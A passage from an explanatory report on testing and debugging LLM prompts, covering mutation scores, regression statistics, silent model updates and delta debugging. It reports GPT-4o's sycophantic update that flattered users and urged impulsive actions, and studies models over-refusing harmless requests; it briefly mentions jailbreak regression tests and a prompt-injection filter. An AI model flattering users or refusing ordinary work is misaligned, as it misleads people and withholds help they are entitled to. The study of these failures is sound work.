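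There are reasons to doubt it for prompts. The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed often made a prompt worse by adding a requirement, which could weaken instructions elsewhere. But most prompt operators delete or alter an existing instruction. A suite could catch all six deletions from the shop's prompt and still miss the damage from adding a seventh instruction, which may appear only in long conversations or unusual complaints. Bhardwaj and muteval also offer operators that replace the model, which are closer to the model updates that caused trouble for some interviewees.

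Damaging a prompt may not make the output worse, either. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on two sets of programming tasks. The 164 tasks in HumanEval have short descriptions, while the 1,055 from LiveCodeBench also have separate limits, examples and format rules. The researchers made the wording of the tasks vaguer, deleted one requirement, or added typing and formatting errors, then ran the models' code against the usual tests.

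Deleting a requirement lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points respectively, and typing and formatting errors lowered it by 1.5 and 0.4. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench tasks often repeating the same information in several places. The shop's prompt is more like a HumanEval task because it gives each instruction only once. In a longer prompt that repeats its rules, more deletions would probably survive the tests because the deleted rule would still appear elsewhere.

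Vaguer wording changed the average LiveCodeBench result only slightly because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On average, 41 tasks per model went from wrong to right and 43 went from right to wrong. In one example, a program had to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The model's first solution subtracted the longest single road when it should have subtracted the longest path. After the researchers deleted a line about the maximum length of a road, the model used the right method. They think the line had led the model to associate the task with a different kind of problem.

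Akli and colleagues identified 47 LiveCodeBench tasks on which at least two models improved and none got worse, and they argue that some details in the original descriptions were misleading. But they ran each prompt only once with greedy decoding, which doesn't guarantee repeatable output, and they didn't rerun the unchanged prompts. The numbers of improvements and failures were also nearly equal, as random variation would produce.

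Chance could also explain much of the overlap between models. If each model's improvements had fallen on tasks at random, vaguer wording would have improved about 58 tasks for at least two models, and deleting a requirement would have improved about 31. The actual numbers were 69 and 27, before the researchers excluded tasks that got worse for another model. The improvement on the road-lengths task may be real, but these totals are weak evidence that many of the others are. The harm is much clearer on HumanEval, where a deletion broke an average of 24 programs per model and fixed about five.

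The kill rules also treat improvements differently. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a significant rise in the pass rate counts as a kill because the tests have detected a change. In muteval, a mutant that improves the replies survives because it passes every check. The shop might then look for a missing test when it should reconsider the deleted instruction.

Both tools are more useful for suggesting tests than for grading a suite. In llm-mutation's example, the tests catch five of seven mutants, a score of 71%. Catching one more would raise the score to 86%, above the tool's recommended minimum of 80% for release. The documentation gives no rule for repeated runs, so whether the suite reaches that minimum could easily depend on chance.

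One of the two surviving mutants was missing the line that sends pricing questions to the sales team. The tool suggests a test in which a customer asks what the enterprise plan costs. This test is worth adding regardless of the mutation score.

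## How can a regression suite tell a real decline from chance?

The shop will want to rerun its tests when it edits its prompt, when it switches to a newer model, and when the provider updates the model without an announcement. After an edit or a planned switch, the shop knows what changed and can usually test the old and new versions side by side. After an unannounced update, it may not know that anything has changed, and the old version may be gone. In all three cases, some messages that passed before will now fail, but some of them would have failed even without the change.

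### Why one new failure proves little

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that regression testing needs fundamental changes before it can work for language models. In their case study, they tested five versions of GPT-3.5 with four prompts that ask a model to label a text as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as the texts, and treated each of the ten pairs of versions as a possible update.

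Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and the same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a short instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples. Developers who used the model's general name got this update automatically.

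In ordinary software, one newly failing test is a good reason to hold back a release. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong after an update. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one label still got worse. A rule that blocked every update with a new failure would therefore block most improvements too.

They proposed judging results by slices, which are groups of similar test inputs, and recording the versions of both the prompt and the model. They also asked for statistical tests that account for non-determinism, but didn't provide any.

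### Running the same prompt twice

Imagine that the shop has 200 test messages, that the chatbot passes each of them 90% of the time, and that the shop runs the whole suite twice without changing anything. On average, the results look like this:

| | Passes the second time | Fails the second time |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the first time** | 162 | 18 |
| **Failed the first time** | 18 | 2 |

The chance that a message passes and then fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, which is 18 messages out of 200. Another 18 fail and then pass. A developer who read only the 18 new failures would see that the chatbot really had made false promises and left out order numbers, and could easily conclude that it had got worse.

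The 18 new passes are the evidence against that conclusion. If nothing has changed, a result that flips is equally likely to flip in either direction. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether the split is too lopsided to be chance:

```
(newly failing - newly passing)² / (newly failing + newly passing)
```

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 18 flips each way, the value is zero. If an edit lowered the pass rate to 80%, the shop could expect about 36 new failures and 16 new passes. The value would be 20²/52, or 7.7, which indicates a real decline. With 200 messages, the test would detect a fall of this size about 80% of the time.

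In this example, pairing the results gives no more power than comparing the totals, because every message is equally hard. Real messages vary in difficulty. If 160 of them always pass and 40 pass half the time, the average is still 90%, but only about ten messages change from pass to fail between two runs, and about ten from fail to pass. The typical chance difference between the runs then falls from 6 messages to about 4.5, so the shop can detect a smaller decline.

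McNemar's test can't identify the cause of a decline, though. The model or the LLM judge may have changed between last month's run of the old prompt and today's run of the new one. The shop should therefore run the old prompt again alongside the new one, with the same model and judge. This control run also shows how many flips to expect when the prompt stays the same.

A control run is even more important if the suite contains only messages that passed before. Suppose the shop keeps the 180 messages that passed the first run and discards the other 20. On the next run about 18 will fail, and none can newly pass. The pass rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 90%, and McNemar's test gives a value of 18, which looks like strong evidence of a decline. But a control run of the old prompt on the same 180 messages would also produce about 18 failures.

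Ma and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind. They set the temperature to zero for the main comparison, then estimated how consistent the models were by running each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the cases where a label got worse, the model had given the same label all 20 times. Chance is unlikely to explain those cases, but it may explain some of the rest.

### Choosing the slices

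An overall score can hide a serious decline in one kind of case. On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the labels that went from right to wrong belonged to toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment as non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of prompt and model that Ma and colleagues tried.

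Ma and colleagues also looked for smaller slices. Toxic comments about code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of those that got worse. Only about 16 of the 74 toxic discussions were in that slice, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be chance.

Small slices cause many false alarms. If the shop divides its 200 messages into ten slices of 20 and raises an alarm whenever a slice's score falls by at least ten points, each slice has a 21% chance of triggering an alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm across the ten slices is about 90%. The shop needs either a few large slices or a correction for multiple tests.

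Somebody also has to choose the slices. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for agents that fix software bugs. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects, where an agent's repair succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

CASPER first calculates ten measurements from the log of each run, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how much of its editing went into a single file. A search program then creates random groupings of the 500 cases into slices and repeatedly combines and alters the best groupings. It looks for slices in which the agent behaved similarly and nearly all the cases passed or nearly all failed. After a change, CASPER runs one to four cases from each slice on the new system and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse.

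Muse and colleagues tried it on two changes of model and two edits to the prompt:

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New rules for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

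The third change reduced the number of solved problems from 282 to 253, although it mainly renamed the command for submitting a repair and added an instruction to finish all work first. Muse and colleagues don't report how many cases flipped in each direction, but a net loss of 29 is significant by McNemar's test unless more than 219 of the 500 cases flipped, so the decline is probably real.

The number of slices that got worse is less reliable. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one extra failure, and they don't report rerunning the unchanged system. They also chose the slices partly for having uniform results on the old system, which creates the same problem as keeping only the messages that passed. A slice of ten cases that all passed can only stay the same or get worse. If each case has a true pass rate of 90%, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails next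 time. Setting the temperature to zero makes such flips rarer, but rounding can still cause them.

CASPER's ranking placed the worsened slices nearer the top than a random order did. On a measure of how quickly a tester going down the list would find them, it scored 8% to 34% higher with one sampled case per slice, and 37% to 46% higher with four. But sampling four cases from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, over 40% of the benchmark, before the tester has a ranking. Random order is also easy to beat because it doesn't use the results of those runs. Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with the simpler method of ranking slices by their number of new failures in the sample.

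The shop can choose its own slices more easily because it knows which mistakes are expensive. Messages about refund demands and dangerous products should have separate slices, even if the chatbot's replies to them look much like its replies to other messages.

### Improvements that make a prompt worse

Developers often add general advice to a prompt, assuming it can only help. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this assumption with two small open models on three tasks of 30 cases each. The models had to extract data from a text into JSON (a standard data format), answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow instructions on matters such as length and format.

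Commey compared the original prompt with four altered ones. A short addition about following instructions made almost no difference. The other three had large effects on Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Cases passed by Qwen 2.5 | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Advice that preserves the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
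| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **All 90 cases** | **50** | **48** | **65** | **69** |

After Commey added the generic rules, the total number of passing cases barely changed, because a gain of 18 in extraction offset a loss of 17 in answers with citations. The "improved" system prompt could more easily mislead a developer who looked only at the total. With that prompt, 15 more cases passed overall, so the developer might release it even though ten fewer answers with citations passed.

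These tests are small, but some of the differences are too big to attribute to chance. The number of answers with citations fell from 26 to 9. Only four cases had failed before, so at most four could have newly passed and at most 21 could have newly failed. Even a split of 21 to 4 would have a probability below 0.1% if the rules had no effect. For Llama 3 8B, passes on the same task fell from 19 to 16 with the "improved" system prompt, which can't be significant however the cases flipped. Even if three had newly failed and none had newly passed, chance would produce such a one-sided split a quarter of the time.

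The probabilities are somewhat optimistic, since Commey made half of the citation cases from templates and similar cases tend to fail together. The extraction gains are also weak evidence about what makes a good prompt in general. The original prompt often put an explanation around valid data, which the tests counted as a failure, so almost any firm instruction about format would have helped. The citation test checked only for a citation mark and certain expected words, so an answer could pass even if the cited document didn't support it.

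Commey ran each case once and did not rerun the original prompt. The results are good evidence that a general improvement to a prompt can damage one task while helping another, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about which wording causes the damage.

### Detecting an update that nobody announced

The shop can run its tests whenever it edits the prompt, but it has to keep testing to catch an unannounced update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that occurred without any change to the interface developers used. They included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

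Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, developed a way to detect a changed model without marking its answers. They asked models to write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features of each text, such as length, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the distribution of one feature in two batches. For example, if 40% of last month's texts and 55% of this month's are shorter than 60 words, the gap at 60 words is 15 percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any length and calculates how often chance would produce one at least as large.

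As a control, the test compared two batches of 11,000 texts from the same model, and it correctly found no difference for any of the five OpenAI models. It found a difference in every comparison between one of these models and the next more capable one. These comparisons used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model. Word count and emotional tone also separated the models well, but readability scores and the number of common verbs sometimes missed a difference.

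An update may reach only some requests at first, so Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from an old model with texts from its replacement. With 22,000 texts in each batch, the test detected a difference of four percentage points in the share of texts from the new model but missed a difference of one point.

The experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and most comparisons were between models of very different sizes. A small update to a current model may be much harder to detect. Like AgentAssay's fingerprints, the method can't show whether a change is good or bad.

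The shop would get more useful evidence by running its own suite every week with an unchanged prompt and a fixed judge. A lasting decline must then come from something other than the prompt, most likely the model. At the 5% level, a weekly test will still raise two or three false alarms a year, so the shop should repeat the test before acting on one. It also needs tests for requirements that its prompt leaves out, because performance on those can decline after an update just as it can on the stated ones.

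### Turning results into a release decision

After running the tests, a company has to decide how much decline to accept. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down the behaviour they require, group their tests by type of risk, and block a new model if any group misses its threshold. They call these checks compatibility gates. In their example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted JSON every time, and never fail a security test.

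Separate thresholds for each group prevent a gain in one from offsetting a loss in another. Commey's "improved" prompt would have passed a test based on a single average, but it could have failed a separate threshold for answers with citations.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable across the models, while tasks that required structured output varied more. Sonnet 4, for example, wrote JavaScript for one task that called for Python.

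Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and they took this as a sign of a silent update. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If a model passes a task 90% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one failure. The differences between models don't establish that each change was a decline either, because the outputs also varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt on the same model.

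They admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. Requiring perfect results is especially awkward, because the model becomes more likely to fail as the number of runs increases. A model that formats its output correctly 99% of the time has a 95% chance of a perfect score in five runs, but only 37% in 100. A minimum pass rate, with the option of an inconclusive verdict, avoids this problem.

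A gate works best when the company controls the release, because the company can then keep an edited prompt or a newer model from customers until the tests are finished. If the provider has already replaced the model, the company can only change the prompt or switch to a backup model.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Providers also test their updates, and one of the best-documented failures of that testing came in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the release.

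OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm from malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and release the update.

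None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Yet the company's written specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

A larger sample wouldn't have solved this, because no statistical test can detect a decline in something that nobody measures. The preference OpenAI saw in the A/B test may have been real, and more users would only have made the company more confident in it.

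OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' doubts, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small, so people outside the company who relied on the model had no warning to test it.

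OpenAI seems to have made its checks stricter since then, though more for safety than for personality. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that testers had already found, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. In September 2026 the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

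### A similar failure from one line of a prompt

Anthropic had a comparable problem in 2026 with its programming assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced the model's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail.

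The line about length resembles the shop's instruction 3. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A drop that small is easy to miss. A tester would need about 2,400 independent runs of each version to detect a fall from 90% to 87% with 90% power. Such a drop can also easily appear by chance when a company tries many prompt lines on many tests, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of comparisons or the uncertainty. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

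The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated experiment on its internal servers and a change in how the program displayed reasoning also made the bug hard to reproduce. A control run is useful only if the tester uses the same version as the customers. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

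Some users thought the explanation was incomplete. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed work to a smaller model, Haiku, more often than people expected. These posts are weak evidence of how often this happened, but one reasonably points out that in automated work, where nobody reads each answer, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effects of individual lines by removing them. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

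## Can a failure be traced to one part of a prompt?

Anthropic's engineers found the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt by removing lines one at a time. Few of the 20 developers Liang and colleagues interviewed worked so methodically. One described debugging as "hit and trial", and another said, "I don't even know what to change in my prompt to get there". Eight said a change did not always fix the error, and three said it could introduce new ones.

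*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a model's own explanations justify an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it, so they are no substitute for tracing a failure to part of the prompt. Fault localisation in ordinary software relies instead on finding something that failing runs have in common and passing runs lack.

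### Why every instruction looks equally suspicious

Spectrum-based fault localisation records which parts of a program each test runs, then gives each part a suspiciousness score. The Ochiai formula is one of several that Kapugama (2026) compares in *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*:

```
suspiciousness = failed / sqrt(total failed × (failed + passed))
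```

Here "failed" and "passed" are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the part, and "total failed" is the number of failing tests in the suite. In the earlier leap-year example, line 2 wrongly returns True and only one of the four tests fails, so the scores are:

| Part of the function | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, check for 400 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
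| Line 1, return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 2, check for 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Line 2, return | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Line 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The faulty return gets the highest score. Suppose the shop adds a seventh instruction to its prompt, "Apologise for late parcels", and the chatbot promises a refund in 30 of 100 runs on a message about a late parcel. The model reads all seven instructions on every run, so each has 30 failing runs and 70 passing ones. Each scores 30 / sqrt(30 × 100), or 0.55, so the formula can't rank one above another.

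Short programs can cause the same difficulty. One of Kapugama's examples is meant to count the letters "a" and "e" in a word but checks for "a" and "d" by mistake. It runs the same lines on "t", where its answer is right, as on "e", where it is wrong. On 136 small programs, ranking lines by coverage alone worked about as well as chance. The ranking improved when Kapugama also recorded whether each condition was true or false. With the two best formulas, a programmer would then have to check a median of 19% of the lines.

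A model's reply comes with no record of that kind. Kapugama also excluded flaky programs, and the same filter would exclude most prompts.

### Deleting instructions at random

The shop can create a contrast by leaving some instructions out of some runs. It can then calculate:

```
effect of a part = failure rate with it - failure rate without it
```

A positive effect means that the part makes the failure more common. Instruction 5, which forbids refund promises, should have a negative effect.

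The simplest way to estimate these effects is to delete one instruction at a time, often called leave-one-out. *ContextCite* (2024) instead deletes random subsets of a document's passages to find out which ones influenced a model's answer. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, ContextCite randomly chooses which passages to keep in each trial and measures how much the deletions change the probability of the original answer. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses each passage's weight as its score.

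If the shop can't access the probabilities, it can count failures instead. Suppose it runs the prompt 400 times, giving each instruction a 50% chance of being included each time. Refund promises appear in 60 of the 200 runs with the seventh instruction and 20 of the 200 without it. The instruction's effect is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Every run provides information about all seven instructions. If the shop split the same 400 runs equally among the full prompt and seven versions that each leave out one instruction, it would have 50 runs of each, and the margin would be about 15 points.

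The disadvantage is that an instruction may have a different effect when half the instructions are missing than it has in the full prompt, which is the one used with customers. The shop could delete fewer instructions per run, but then each instruction would be missing from fewer runs, and the estimate of its effect would be less precise.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) used a similar regression to link parts of system prompts to performance in several languages. Some parts were associated with better results, and others made little difference. Instructions about role, style and behaviour were associated with lower accuracy and consistency, sometimes because the model's output followed the style instructions at the expense of the task. A harmless-looking line about tone may therefore be the cause of a failure.

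All of these methods require many model calls when the prompt is long. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are needed to approximate, all at once, the effects of deleting each part on its own.

### Delta debugging a refused prompt

Delta debugging searches for a small piece of an input that still causes the failure. It deletes large blocks first and keeps a deletion whenever the failure persists. If no deletion preserves the failure, it cuts the input into smaller blocks and tries again. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed the standard version, called ddmin, for ordinary programs.

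Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, used it to study overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. One of their examples is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The user wants to stop a computer program. If the model refuses any text that contains "kill", the search might go like this:

| Query | Text sent to the model | Reply | Next step |
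|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | python process running in the background? | Answer | Restore the first five words |
| 2 | How do I kill a | Refusal | Discard the last six words |
| 3 | I kill a | Refusal | Discard "How do" |
| 4 | kill a | Refusal | Discard "I" |
| 5 | a | Answer | Restore "kill" |
| 6 | kill | Refusal | Stop |

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one remaining word would end the refusal. It is not necessarily the shortest fragment that the model refuses. With longer prompts, DDOR first deletes whole sentences, then single words.

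DDOR then uses another model to rewrite only the phrase it has found. In the example, that model replaced "kill" with "terminate", and the original model answered the question.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Finding a phrase took about 14 queries per prompt on average. A small model labeled each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched the majority view of three experts on 394 of 400 replies. Rewriting only the located phrases turned 69% of the refusals into answers.

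That figure is the average of an 86% repair rate on XSTest, a set of short handwritten prompts, and a 52% rate on the longer prompts in OR-Bench. On OR-Bench, rewriting the entire prompt worked more often (64%) than rewriting only the located phrase, but it changed the meaning more.

A longer prompt can contain several phrases that would each cause a refusal, and DDOR returns only one of them. If both "kill" and "attack" do so, replacing only "kill" won't prevent the refusal. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the phrase it returns a "minimal sufficient trigger", meaning that it is enough to cause a refusal when sent alone, and warn against treating it as the unique root cause.

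Some of the refusals may also have been right. Zhou and colleagues had three experts label 300 prompts from OR-Bench, half of them from its set of supposedly harmless prompts. The reported error rates imply that the experts considered 56 of those 150 unsafe. One prompt in that set is a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate. Rewriting such a prompt so that the model answers it makes things worse.

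The repair rate is also an imperfect test of the diagnosis, because rewording another part of the prompt might have worked too. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with rewriting the whole prompt and with retraining the model, but rewriting a different phrase of the same length would have been a better control. They found that all 994 phrases their method located for GPT-5 concerned safety. However, the prompts came from a benchmark of dangerous-sounding requests, so many randomly chosen phrases would have concerned safety too.

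### Shrinking prompts that work

Delta debugging can also show which parts of a working prompt are needed for a correct output. In this case, the search deletes parts of the prompt and keeps each deletion if the output is still correct.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied this to a few-shot prompt, which teaches a task through worked examples. The prompt's 1,749 characters of examples showed the model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test requests. They then repeated the check and marked the deletion as unresolved if the result changed.

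Across six open models and two temperatures, the search removed an average of 65% of the characters. The share ranged from 38% for Mistral Small to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B. Explanations of how one example related to the next were among the easiest parts to remove.

The repeated check did not make the results fully reliable. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times, only four of the six models matched their original results every time at temperature zero, and three did at 0.5. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, left one requirement out of each formula for one of the requests.

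Which text remained also depended on the model. The prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B at temperature zero produced no valid output on any of the other five models. A sentence that one model doesn't need may therefore be essential to another. The study used only one prompt, with two test requests, so it is weak evidence about which kinds of text are generally unnecessary.

*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortened the descriptions of 600 agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a request calls for them. The agent reads the descriptions to decide which skill it needs. The researchers deleted clauses from each description as long as a simulated agent still picked the right skill from a short list of similar ones. This cut the length by 48% on average. Many skills had no description or a very short one, so a model first wrote a longer one, which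 left more to delete.

The researchers then tried the shortened descriptions in a real agent, Claude Code. Of the 600 skills, 64 failed to load even with their original descriptions. Of the other 536, 252 worked with the shortened descriptions, 245 worked after the researchers restored some of the deleted clauses, and 39 needed the full original text. The simulated agent had approved too many deletions in more than half of these 536 cases. If the shop uses a substitute for its real chatbot to find a fault, it should check the result on the real chatbot.

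### One wrong verdict can ruin the search

Delta debugging never returns to text it has discarded, so a chance error can affect the rest of the search. DDOR sent each shortened prompt to the model only once, at temperature zero, which does not guarantee the same reply every time. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 51% in a search with 14 queries and 87% in one with 40.

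If the model happens to refuse the first fragment in the example, "python process running in the background?", the algorithm permanently discards "kill". The model answers every later fragment, so the search wrongly identifies six harmless words as the cause. The opposite error, in which the model happens to answer a fragment it would normally refuse, usually does less damage because the algorithm restores some unnecessary text that it may still remove later.

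Repeating each query and taking the majority verdict helps:

| Runs of each shortened prompt | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance of an error in 40 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% |

But this works only if a prompt fails almost always or almost never. The shop's chatbot promises a refund in 30% of runs, so the full prompt would pass by majority vote, leaving no failure to trace. The shop could look for a customer message that triggers the promise almost every time. Otherwise, it has to compare failure rates. Distinguishing 30% from 10% with 90% power takes 79 runs of each version of the prompt.

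Delta debugging also assumes that adding text to a failing fragment never makes the failure disappear. Gao and colleagues call a test with this property monotone. Prompts often break the assumption. A model might refuse the single word "kill" but answer a question about killing a Python process, because the extra words make the meaning clear.

If the oracle reports only pass or fail, delta debugging may also shorten an input to one that fails for a different reason. For example, a model might refuse "I kill a" because it looks like the start of a threat, which has nothing to do with the original question. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system for translating programs written in the old business language COBOL, addresses this problem in ordinary code. It first tries to repair the program using the full input, and shortens the input only in the last round.

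### Redundant and conflicting instructions

Deleting one line of a prompt at a time can mislead, even with enough runs to measure every failure rate exactly. Suppose a shop's prompt tells its chatbot to "offer to make up for late parcels" and also that "we always put our mistakes right". The chatbot promises refunds in 30% of runs if the prompt contains either line or both. Deleting just one leaves the rate at 30%, so neither line appears to cause the failure.

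Two instructions can cause a failure by conflicting with each other. Instruction 4 requires the chatbot to ask for an order number. If someone adds "Don't ask the customer any questions", the chatbot may give up without helping. Deleting either instruction solves the problem, so each one appears to be the cause.

| Failure rate with: | Two redundant lines | Two conflicting lines |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 40% |
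| Only one, whichever it is | 30% | 5% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| **Effect found by deleting one from the full prompt** | **0 points** | **35 points** |
| **Effect found by random deletion** | **12.5 points** | **17.5 points** |

Random deletion detects the redundant lines because some of its runs leave out both. It still doesn't show how the lines are related. For that, the shop can calculate their interaction:

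```
interaction = rate with both - rate with only A - rate with only B + rate with neither
```

The result is -25 points for the redundant pair and +35 for the conflicting one, whereas it would be zero if the two effects were additive. The calculation doesn't show which of the conflicting instructions to delete. The shop has to decide that based on whether it needs the order number.

Some researchers treat the zero score for duplicates as an advantage. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by how much information it adds to the rest, so that repeating a line doesn't make it look more important. They argue that if two people give the same directions to a café, most of the credit should go to one of them. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero. That may be acceptable in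 a summary of what a model relied on, but someone looking for a fault would miss both causes.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents. If every agent has an identical copy, removing one agent makes no difference because its copy can do the same work.

Interactions between parts of a prompt are common enough to matter. One developer told Liang and colleagues that two changes that worked well separately could "become a terrible experience" together. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) measured these interactions by running five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems with all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency.

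On the two GPT-4o models, combining instructions about output format, persona and urgency lowered the share of correct programs by 3 to 12 percentage points more than expected from their separate effects. The largest gap, 12.2 points, came from asking GPT-4o-mini for JSON output, giving it an expert persona and adding a moderate note of urgency. The two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better with a structured format.

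Jadhav and colleagues ran each prompt only once per problem, and 12.2 points is the most extreme of 40 interactions, so chance probably makes the effect look larger than it is. All five models are also old now. But the results show why testing each instruction separately can miss a fault.

Other experiments have found interactions in different kinds of prompt. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), telling models to verify a claim independently made them less likely, on average, to choose a target answer. But it nearly doubled the extra influence of stating that answer assertively, from 20.5 to 40.2 points. *PRISM* (2026) tested 15 pairs of instructions for LLM judges and found that the typical interaction was about a third as large as the typical effect of a single instruction.

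Seven instructions form 21 pairs, and 20 form 190, so testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. The shop can test only pairs that concern the same behaviour, such as those among its instructions on refunds and apologies. For much longer inputs, *SPEX* (2025) uses techniques from coding theory to find interactions among more than 1,000 parts without testing every combination.

### Deleting an instruction or replacing it

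Deleting a part also removes anything that depended on it. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this matters in a security filter that checks for prompt injection, instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Simple rules handle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier, a small model that labels each input as malicious or benign.

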